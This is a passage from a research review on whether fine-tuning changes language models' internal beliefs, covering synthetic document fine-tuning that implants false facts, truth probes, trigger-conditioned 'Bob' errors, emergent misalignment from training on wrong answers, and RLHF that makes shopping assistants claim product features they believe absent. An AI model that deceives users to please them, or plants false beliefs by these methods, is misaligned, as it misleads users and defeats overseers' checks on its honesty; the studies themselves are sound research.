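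The repair seems to involve more than a change in readout in OLMo 2, although the results so far look like one. Stitching placed the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, and patching showed that in OLMo 2 it began at the statement. When the base model received the tuned model's layer 12 states for only the words of the statement, it gained 82 per cent of the improvement, even though every layer above and every other token still came from the base model. This also happened when the question came after the statement, so the tuned model must have represented the statement differently before it reached the question. In Apertus, the statement's states carried at most 23 per cent of the repair.

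The probes alone would not have revealed this, because they scored perfectly on OLMo 2 both before and after post-training. Yet post-training had put the information into a form that the old upper layers could use. A probe trained on simple statements gives some idea of what changed. In the base model, it classified negated statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28, as though the word "not" were missing. After supervised fine-tuning, its d′ was 0.69.

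### The same layers trained on different labels

Post-training repaired judgements of whether a statement was true but damaged judgements of whether an AI had written a text. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests for the first kind of judgement but none for the second. Perhaps models learn to read out a judgement correctly only if the data contain valid examples of it.

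He tested this by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Every copy trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Most copies also trained on 1,994 judgements of German news articles, and only the labels or the question differed from copy to copy. In one version, the labels followed a stereotype by marking the more formal articles as AI-written. In another, the model judged the articles' topics instead of their authorship.

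| Extra training judgements | New articles like those in training | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

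About 2,000 correct labels were enough to make the model good at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but they also made it worse than chance on chat messages.

To explain the failure, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the original base model and applied it to the chat messages. The probe classified them the wrong way round. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Training seems to have connected the model's answers to a feature that the base model already represented and that was misleading for chats. Authorship probes applied at the text itself changed very little in any of the versions he tested.

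This is one of the cleanest tests of whether data or location matters, because every copy had adapters in the same places and the labels determined whether its judgement got better or worse. The test doesn't explain the original decline, because the copy with no extra judgements stayed close to the base model. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which updated all the weights on about 940,000 conversations, had lowered the model's scores on newspaper articles and textbook summaries to about −0.5.

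### Early weights can change a readout

Laubrock's results for OLMo 2 are hard to reconcile with the location thesis, at least with its claim that updates to early layers change beliefs. In a single round of supervised fine-tuning, changes in the lower half of the network altered how the model used a text to judge authorship, but there was no sign that the model's internal states at the text carried the difference. Changes in the same half also altered how the model represented negated statements. Depth therefore didn't distinguish changes in how the model used its representations from changes in the representations themselves.

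The results are weaker evidence about whether late updates change only words. Putting tuned upper layers on top of base lower layers didn't reproduce the decline in judging authorship, but that shows only that the late weights weren't responsible for this particular change. A model also judges authorship from the prompt, whereas it has to recall facts such as the temperature for baking a cake.

Late layers do contribute to other effects of post-training. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) decoded a next-token prediction from every layer of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and measured how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. In the tuned models, the predictions stayed further from the final one until later in the network. Of the components tested, late feed-forward blocks influenced this delay most. This is compatible with Laubrock's results, because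 early weights could determine which answer a model favours while late weights determine when its prediction settles.

### Training that strengthens internal beliefs

A study of flight recommendations shows that fine-tuning can create or strengthen something much closer to a belief than a mere change in answers. On their own, Laubrock's authorship results might suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model answers while its representations stay fixed.

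Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, used a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to the same user over five rounds. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which the model can't see. After each round, the model learns which flight the user wanted. If the user picks a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, the model should put more weight on the possibility that price matters to them. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to do this:

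P(θ | choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | θ) × P(θ | earlier choices)

where θ is a possible set of preferences. An ideal assistant would then recommend the flight with the highest expected value under these probabilities.

The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had no training on the task. Another had learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes when the evidence was thin. The third had learned to predict the flight the user actually wanted. The two fine-tuned versions differed only in their training labels.

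| Measure | Trained on ideal assistant | Trained on user's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error of decoded belief before last choice | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error of decoded belief after last choice | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy after injecting a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement if computed from decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The second and third rows come from probes that decoded the model's probabilities for the user's preferences. The error is the divergence of these probabilities from the ideal assistant's, so lower is better. The probabilities became readable in layers 15 to 25 of the fine-tuned models, while the model without fine-tuning showed no such pattern.

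To test whether the models used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from cases with a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended the result into each model's activations. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when it should. The model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations usually responded correctly, but the model trained on the user's choices performed close to chance. Blending in a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

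Injecting beliefs worked best in the middle layers and stopped working near the top, even though probes could still decode the beliefs there. This is another case where a probe finds information the model no longer seems to use.

The last row of the table separates the quality of a belief from how well a model uses it. The researchers calculated the best flight directly from each model's decoded beliefs. For the model trained on the ideal assistant, the calculated choices were hardly better than its own recommendations, so it was already using its beliefs about as well as possible. For the other model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so it represented more about the user than it used in its recommendations. Similarly, transplanting beliefs from the better model raised the other's accuracy on the injection test from 0.52 to 0.61, still far short of 0.77.

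Tsvilodub and colleagues think their results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, because fine-tuning made the models act on most of what they encoded. But the beliefs were not readable in the untrained model, and they were more accurate after training on one set of labels than on the other. These findings are hard to describe as a change of format. However, the beliefs are about a user introduced in the prompt, and training gave the model no incentive to retain anything it had previously learned to be false.

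## When an implanted false fact behaves like knowledge

Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F is a harder test of whether fine-tuning can change beliefs than teaching it a user's flight preferences, because only the baking claim requires the model to give up something it already learned.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The method that produced the cake model is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues used four steps:

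1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then came up with ideas for individual documents, wrote them and revised them, producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages.
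4. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA to predict every token of this text except the marker.

Models trained without the marker and the web pages often brought up the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions. Including both means a model can learn the claim without picking up this habit. Training on fewer documents also reduces the habit and weakens the traces of training that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes, but the model then believes the claim less.

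Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model, and grouped them by plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

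The cake claim counts as egregious. Its documents also recommend frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim and kept the most convincing one. For editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and wrote these into one feed-forward layer with AlphaEdit, which avoids directions that other facts use. Another model then judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

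### Indirect tasks and direct challenges

Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the false claims in indirect tasks such as writing code, and in Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unknown quantities). A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although trained only on English documents. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim but rarely affected the indirect tasks.

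SDF models maintained false claims under direct challenge more often than prompted models did. When told that its recent training had included something false, an SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The prompted and edited models both answered that voters had rejected it. In four-turn debates, SDF models usually maintained their claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent to accept them, while prompted models often conceded.

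Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF models were only pretending to believe implanted claims by devising situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend that a claim was true often abandoned it in these situations. SDF models abandoned subtle claims and claims about past events much less often.

Implanted beliefs were more fragile when the claims were egregiously false. The model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. The best predictor of whether a claim could be implanted was how likely the original model was to choose the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

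Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. It switched position in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one response about baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Training had evidently changed which figure the model treated as correct without erasing the old one. The researchers caution that future models may get better at questioning their beliefs.

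Detailed contrary evidence from a web search made SDF models abandon many of the implanted claims. But fake search results supporting those false claims swayed the original model about as strongly, so the reversals may show only that models defer to search results.

### Probes that look for implanted claims

The standard truth probe classified all but the most egregious claims implanted by SDF as true, and the facts they replaced as false. Claims that were only given in a prompt also passed, even though no weights had changed and the models readily abandoned them. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

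Slocum and colleagues then built a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The test also covered 20 subjects on which the model had received no new training. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on the other 59, then tested it on that subject. Because half of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

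The probe identified the egregious and subtle claims as false. It missed all five claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For those eight, no single direction that also worked on other subjects separated the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge.

Detecting an implanted claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe's direction into interpretable features, some concerned falsehood and hypothetical scenarios, but others concerned whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected that the documents had presented a claim as surprising.

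### Broad updates or varied documents

AlphaEdit changed one layer and implanted beliefs poorly, while LoRA, which normally changes every layer, implanted them well. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that implanting a belief requires a broad update.

The number of directions in the update doesn't explain the difference. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it implanted the claims strongly after ten. So a very narrow update can create a deep belief with more training. AlphaEdit's change to its single layer could have a rank above 1, because each sentence it writes can add another direction. These results don't show whether depth matters, because a rank-1 adapter can still change all the layers.

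The methods also differed in their data. SDF used about 20 million tokens of varied documents for each claim, while AlphaEdit used a list of short sentences. Slocum and colleagues had trouble fitting their claims into such sentences. Without enough context, the model couldn't connect the facts to one another, but extra words made the representations used for editing less precise.

To measure the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but used the claims much less in indirect tasks. A model can predict paraphrases by memorising a few sentences, but having the claim available in many contexts helps it predict a safety manual,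 a recipe and a news story.

This may explain why giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. But a lack of variety can't explain all of AlphaEdit's failures, because AlphaEdit also did worse than SDF on direct questions, where variety hardly mattered.

Slocum and colleagues also added warnings to the training documents that their content was false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. They then trained models on conversations that began with a system prompt listing the false claims and telling the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the models no longer believed the claims.

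The researchers suggest that training changed a part of the model responsible for role-play instead of its ordinary beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the prompt already accounted for the false answers, so fitting them required little other change to the model. Under either explanation, how the claims were presented made the difference, although training may also have changed different weights each time, because using the same adapters only determines which weights can change.

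These comparisons show that data can determine how deep an implanted belief is, but they don't show that location is irrelevant. To test that, someone would have to train two models on the same 40,000 documents, one with adapters only in the layer that AlphaEdit edits and the other with adapters only in the late layers, until both gave the false answer equally often.

### False answers that appear in the late layers

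In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured how preferences change from layer to layer. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal, and appeared in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose. The share of texts giving the false answer ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across runs.

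Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to track preferences between true and false answers. The lens takes the vector at the prompt's last token, at any layer, and converts it into token scores as though it had come from the final layer. The score of the true answer's first token minus that of the false answer's first token is positive when the lens output favours the true answer.

| Texts with the false answer (%) | False answers given, all models (%) | Final-layer preference, 3B model |
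|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 | about +3 to +4 |
| 50 | 27–33 | −1.5 |
| 90 | over 55 | −4.5 |
| 100 | over 55 | −7.3 |

The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones rather than becoming unsure. Preferences tended to stay stable for a long time and then flip suddenly.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false preferences were concentrated in layers 25 to 36. For example, after the model was trained on false texts, the lens still ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" until about layer 28, then shifted sharply to "tiger". When Churina and colleagues patched the last token's vector from a clean model into the corresponding layer of a model trained on falsehoods, they restored up to 56.8 per cent of the true preferences. Patching worked best near the top of the network.

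A change to early weights could produce these results, even though they seem to support the location thesis, with the truth surviving in the lower layers while the late layers change the answer. Suppose training alters only layer 5, so that the vector at the word "Tower" in a question about the Eiffel Tower comes to represent Rome. Attention in layer 28 then copies this information to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The logit lens, which reads only the last token, would show no sign of Rome until layer 28.

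Patching would give a similarly misleading result. If the experimenter restored the last token's vector at layer 10, layer 28 would still copy "Rome" from the earlier word. Restoring it at layer 30 would bring back "Paris". The false answer would appear in the late layers and respond only to patching there, even though fine-tuning had not changed any weights in those layers.

Churina and colleagues warn that differences between layers don't identify the cause, and they interpret the patching results as evidence about where the model expresses a belief. When they compared whole representations, they found large changes in the earliest layers as well as the last ones.

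The logit lens also gives only weak evidence that the true answer survived in the lower layers. It favoured "cheetah" by about 18 points before the first layer had run. The vector at the last position is then just the embedding of the prompt's last token, which contains nothing about the question, so this preference can't be a belief about animals. Averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers showed almost no preference even early in training. As Lad and colleagues found, predictions read directly from a model's lower layers are a poor guide to its final answer.

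Swapping weights between models is a better way to find the cause. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) used this method to trace the recall of newly trained facts partly to attention and partly to feed-forward blocks in the final layers, which extract information about the subject. The paper avoids activation patching because patching overwrites information that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If late feed-forward blocks help retrieve facts, they do more than choose the wording of an answer. Late weights may well have contributed to the false answers in Churina and colleagues' models too, but showing this would require a similar swap.

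It is also unclear how deeply these models believed the false answers. Churina and colleagues define belief as a preference between two answers, which is only one of the four tests. Models from early in training could often give a coherent explanation when shown their own false answer, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. But the prompt already contained the false answer, and models often defend mistakes they would recognise in a fresh conversation. In Russian, the models gave more unclear answers and fewer of the trained falsehoods, whereas the beliefs of Slocum and colleagues' models carried over fully to other languages.

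### Effects on other beliefs

If a model absorbs a false claim, related beliefs should change and unrelated ones should not. The forum study *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* fine-tuned 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on SDF documents containing false claims about cake baking, a new dwarf planet, and mathematics that gives different results in different places. It then used difference-of-means truth probes to test both expectations.

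The table shows the average probe score for plainly true statements minus the average for plainly false ones, in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False: cake baking | 0.78 |
| False: new dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| False: variable mathematics | 0.67 |
| Control: travel bookings | 0.88 |
| Control: assistant conversations | 0.89 |
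| Control: mathematics problems | 0.75 |

The study concludes that training on false facts specifically makes truth harder to separate from falsehood. The mathematics control undermines this conclusion, because training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap between true and false statements more than training on false documents about cakes did. Refitting the probes didn't remove the effect of the false facts, so outdated probes weren't the cause. But training on any unusual kind of text might have the same effect. Synthetic documents about true facts, written in the same style as the false ones, would have been a better control.

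The effects on related beliefs also varied. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe score for the claim about variable mathematics rose from 0.40 to 0.94, and the scores for 20 related statements rose by an average of 0.16. The score for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to only 0.47, and the scores for statements that should have become more likely along with it didn't rise. In the smaller model, the scores for related statements about cakes rose by 0.27, but unrelated beliefs changed as well.

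Claims that looked least likely before training tended to rise most, but Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims were hardest to implant. Both can be true because a claim that starts at 0.09 has much more room to rise than one that starts at 0.85, and can still end up lower.

SDF can also change a model's statements about a subject without changing its actions. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour in later tasks. Training on political opinions expressed in conversations did affect behaviour in later tasks. This limits how far one can generalise from the oven code, because a program uses a baking temperature directly, whereas information about factory farming affects a decision only if the model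 also treats the subject as important.

Training a model on one false claim can make it more likely to accept unfamiliar things as real, even if the training documents never mention them. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B with SDF, each on a different false claim, then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional. For invented names such as "the Ondari River", the average probability of "real" rose from 0.8 per cent in the original model to 34.3 per cent after SDF. It hardly changed for real things, and rose only from 0.2 to 6.3 per cent for famous fictions such as Hogwarts.

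Some wider effects come from narrow training itself. Churina and colleagues report that training on false texts severely damaged common-sense reasoning on the HellaSwag benchmark. In the 3-billion-parameter model, scores fell by an average of 0.12 to 0.16 from the original 0.53. But a control model trained on texts without falsehoods also lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints, so the falsehoods may not have caused the loss at that size.

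### False facts supplied in the prompt

SDF normally requires a new training run for each set of false claims. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept facts from a tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training document follows a tag that contains the fact it describes, and the model learns to predict the document but not the tag. Some documents describe true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested the model on facts that were not in its training data.

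On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B used the tagged fact without citing the tag in 9 per cent of responses. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. A model that had never been given documents about Apple being founded in 1995 could calculate the company's age from that date, and its reasoning included a claim to remember the founding.

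Training changed how the model uses the tag's contents. The model now treats whichever claim is in the tag as true, and no weights change to store that claim, so the location of the update can't explain which claims the model believes.

However, a model might use the fact while still representing it as false. Sutradhar and Roger test for this by applying the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to the middle layers. They count words such as "false" among the ten highest-scoring words at each position. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag.

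| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF, on this fact | 0.006 | – |
| Ordinary SDF, on another fact | 0.324 | – |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 |

After prompt-conditioned training, false facts in the tag looked almost the same as true ones. Even with the lens refitted to each trained model, false and true facts still differed by no more than 0.004.

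Training also weakened this signal outside the tag. For false statements placed in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. A low count in the tag may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to accept statements in the system prompt, not just belief in a particular fact.

The model's behaviour under challenge was less convincing than these measurements. After a user had disputed a false fact twice, the prompt-conditioned model still maintained it in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model, but ordinary SDF models maintained it more often than either. The lens readings had almost no correlation (0.03) with which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend. After reinforcement learning against citing the tag, the model maintained the false fact in 55 per cent of conversations,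 and facts with lower falsity counts tended to survive more often (a correlation of −0.37).

The method may also work less well in larger models. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B used the tagged fact in about 90 per cent of its responses to simple questions, but at most 20 per cent used it without citing the tag. Most responses openly relied on the tag instead of presenting the fact as the model's own knowledge.

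## Honesty when a model is trained to say what it represents as false

If a fine-tuned model says to bake cakes at 450°F, its developer will want to know whether the model is mistaken or dishonest. An assertion is honest if it matches what the model believes, and accurate if it matches the facts.

| | Believes 350°F | Believes 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts 350°F | honest, accurate | dishonest, accurate |
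| Asserts 450°F | dishonest, inaccurate | honest, inaccurate |

Training can change a model's accuracy without changing its honesty, or the reverse. Suppose the correct temperature is 350°F, and a model believes this and says so. If training changes both its belief and its answer to 450°F, the model becomes inaccurate but is still honest. If training changes only the belief and the model still says 350°F, its answer is accurate but no longer honest.

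Changing only what a model asserts affects both its accuracy and its honesty. A model that believes the answer is 450°F but learns to give the correct answer, 350°F, becomes accurate and dishonest, and a test that checked only its answers would show an improvement.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing what language models assert under pressure to lie with what they answer when asked neutrally. It measures accuracy separately, as agreement between a model's beliefs and the facts. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (−0.60).

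This method can't show whether the cake model is honest, because the model says 450°F even without pressure. It would give that trained answer to a neutral question, so the benchmark would probably count it as honest whichever temperature it represented as correct.

### Models that err on cue

An early experiment avoided this problem by training models to answer the same questions both correctly and incorrectly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on 12 tasks each. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's sums were too high by one in the first digit, so he accepted 23 + 45 = 78.

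The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to track either. Bob's prompts show which one it learned. They scored each probe by

share recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

where A is the probe's AUC for correct answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained to predict Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best AUC was then 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, or about three quarters of the gap.

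Probes in the earliest layers found little, those in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, and those in the late layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. This pattern resembles the division of labour in the location thesis, but the rank-8 LoRA adapters covered the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer, so the result doesn't show which weights produced the errors. A new probe, fitted to Bob's prompts with correct labels, could still recover the truth from the final layer with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts.

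Full fine-tuning gave similar results. The best probes recovered 69 per cent of the gap in the harder test, compared with 76 per cent after LoRA (these averages leave out the largest model). Restricting the update to a few directions, as LoRA does, therefore helped to preserve the information about truth that probes could read, but most of it survived even when training could change every weight.

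These models had to keep track of the truth to answer Alice's prompts, but training on the cake documents creates no such need. It is also debatable whether the models were dishonest. Some of the tasks asked whether Bob thinks a certain city is a capital, and answering "yes" may be an honest report of Bob's opinion.

### Training on increasingly wrong answers

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models only on wrong answers. They took questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and had a model write a wrong answer to each. The model then rewrote every answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second model rated all the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness.

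Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, the model gave Madrid in one first-level answer, London in one third-level answer, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico in one fifth-level answer. The levels are evidently rough, since London is no further from the truth than Madrid.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level and then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject, of the kind used to detect emergent misalignment. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with over 60 per cent after training on the worst. The models kept most of their general abilities, so the misaligned answers were not simply the result of a general loss of ability.

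The researchers attribute the misalignment to disbelief. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training, with correlations stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and 0.7 on another. But very wrong answers are also absurd, and a model could learn from them to play an assistant who misleads people on purpose. The changes in the models' activations fit both explanations. Of the eight character traits the researchers tracked, dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism increased most, and they increased more when the training answers were more wrong.

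The three tests gave conflicting results, so it is hard to establish what the fine-tuned models believed. Their free-text answers were wrong, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answers, and the truth probe separated true from false less well as the training answers got worse.

Part of the explanation may be that the free-text questions had the same format as the training data, while the multiple-choice test did not. That test required the model to choose a letter from six options (the true answer and one answer from each level), and nothing in its training had rewarded choosing a wrong letter. Training could therefore have changed how the model writes answers without changing how it chooses among options, much as Update B in the toy model changed the city answer but not the language answer.

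The probe's results suggest that something inside the model changed too, so the preference for the right letter is weak evidence that the model still represented the right answer as true while writing the wrong one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement between the tests internal inconsistency and suggest that it produces the misalignment.

### One false fact, framed in two ways

Wrong answers to thousands of unrelated questions don't add up to a coherent picture of the world, but a single false fact can be part of one. The researchers therefore chose 12 facts that the original model clearly knew, such as the result of the 2016 referendum in which the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. For each fact, they generated two sets of false answers to the same kinds of question:

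- Instructed assertion: the prompt told the model to answer as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
- Immersive story: the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including what happened afterwards, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. The framing could affect the model only through how the answers were written.

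After training, every model asserted its false fact. To measure how far each one still believed the true fact, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If true statements about the referendum score 3 on average, false ones score 1, and s is 2, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means that the false version now scores higher.

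The immersive story left most models with a negative value. It produced less misalignment than instructed assertion did for 11 of the 12 facts on the first set of test questions and for all 12 on the second. Within each framing, models that kept more belief in the truth tended to be more misaligned. On the second set, the correlation was 0.96 for instructed assertion and 0.80 for the immersive story.

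These correlations leave out Pluto, whose models were more misaligned than their surviving belief would predict. With only 11 facts left, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.95, so the strength of the relationship is quite uncertain. Surviving belief can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the story were less misaligned than others with the same level of surviving belief.

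The probe is also hard to treat as a measure of belief. Among the single facts, misalignment was worst where the probe still clearly separated truth from falsehood, but in the experiment with five levels of wrongness, it was worst where the probe separated them least. Internal inconsistency could explain both results, but only because it allows a different test to reveal the surviving belief in each case.

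Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used supervised LoRA for every model and mention no difference in where they put the adapters. If the location of the update was fixed, with the same weights trainable under both framings, the wording of the answers determined how far the false fact displaced the true one. As with Slocum and colleagues' comparisons, however, the two datasets may have moved the same adapters in different directions.

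The two framings differed only subtly in wording. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25 per cent of the answers in any of the false datasets, and a language model judging harm flagged even fewer. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the framings apart 89 per cent of the time for facts it had trained on, but only 60 per cent for a new fact, where chance is 50 per cent. A developer who read both datasets probably could not have told which would do more damage.

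### Training that rewards pleasing claims

Developers seldom train models on deliberate falsehoods, but ordinary preference training can reward a model for stating them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded responses for satisfying the user. The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer who could see only prices asked whether a product had some feature, and the assistant had a description that confirmed the feature, ruled it out or didn't mention it.

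The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Description given to the assistant | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Doesn't mention it | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The description was in the prompt, so the model could not have forgotten it. But training might have made the model misread it. To check, the researchers also asked about the feature in a multiple-choice format and treated the probability of "true" as the model's belief, p. They then compared p with the model's claim, y, which is 1 if the model asserts the feature and 0 if it denies it:

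Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose the model's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it says the first two have the feature and the others don't, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says only the first and last have the feature, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A model that said the opposite of what it believed about every product would also have an index of 0.05, so a low value can mean either sincerity or systematic lying.

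RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model made more assertions, mainly where its belief was low, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a single test of belief. *Knowingly Wrong* shows that a model's multiple-choice preference for the truth can stay the same when other measures change, so the preference is weak evidence that the model's beliefs are intact. The index would also rise if the model learned to say yes to nearly everything, as the table suggests it did. A truth probe or an indirect task, such as choosing a product on the customer's behalf, would show whether the model still used the information it had stopped reporting.

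### When models take back their errors

If preference training can weaken the link between belief and assertion, other training might strengthen it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction, in which a model gives a wrong answer and immediately acknowledges the error. Yang and Jia collected errors that the model could recognise in a separate conversation. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

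Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted at most 26 per cent of these errors, and in some tests fewer than 3 per cent. The models might have represented the other wrong answers as false and still not retracted them. To test this, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on unrelated questions and applied them just after the model's answer. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. So in most cases the model seems to have represented its wrong answer as correct just after giving it, although it could retrieve the contrary fact when asked directly.

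Steering experiments support this account. When the researchers pushed the activations at the end of an answer towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70 per cent of their answers, including correct ones. Pushing towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero. The most effective layers varied between models. For example, they were layers 6 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 8 to 30 in OLMo 2 7B.

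These results make honesty harder to define, because a model can have one belief while it writes an answer and retrieve another when someone asks a follow-up question. The claim about Clinton would be honest if judged by the belief the model had while writing it, but dishonest if judged by the one it retrieved later. The model has no settled belief about her birthplace under the operational definition of belief.

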